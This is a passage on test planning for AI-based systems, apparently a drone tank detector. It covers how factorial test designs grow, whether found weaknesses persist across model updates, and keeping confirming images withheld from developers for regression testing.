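Each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Adding clutter at three levels to the drone's plan increases it from 108 cells to 324, and adding whether the tank is under a net doubles that to 648. The number of coefficients in an equation with main effects and two-way interactions grows more slowly, from 34 to 52 and then to 63. Lanus and Freeman note that the number of tests needed to include every pair of levels grows more slowly still, with the logarithm of the number of factors. But these reductions rely on sparsity of effects, and each added factor extends that assumption to more of the possible interactions.

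The money may also go to a factor that soon stops mattering. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that a model's behavior changes whenever developers update its training data. In one case, adding a thousand images of children to the training data removed the collisions that a search had found. But some weaknesses last longer. In tests of software agents, *ProbeAgent* (2026) found specific errors that persisted after a change of model, and related versions of an agent shared more of their failures.

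The likely cause of a weakness is a reasonable guide to whether it will last. An image holds less information about an object that is small or low in contrast, and retraining can only partly compensate, so both factors should stay in the test plan permanently. A detector's reliance on track marks comes from its training images and may disappear in the next version. Testers can save the images that confirmed each weakness and run every new version on them before deciding which factors to test again in flight. They have to withhold these images from the developer, as they do the independent test dataset.
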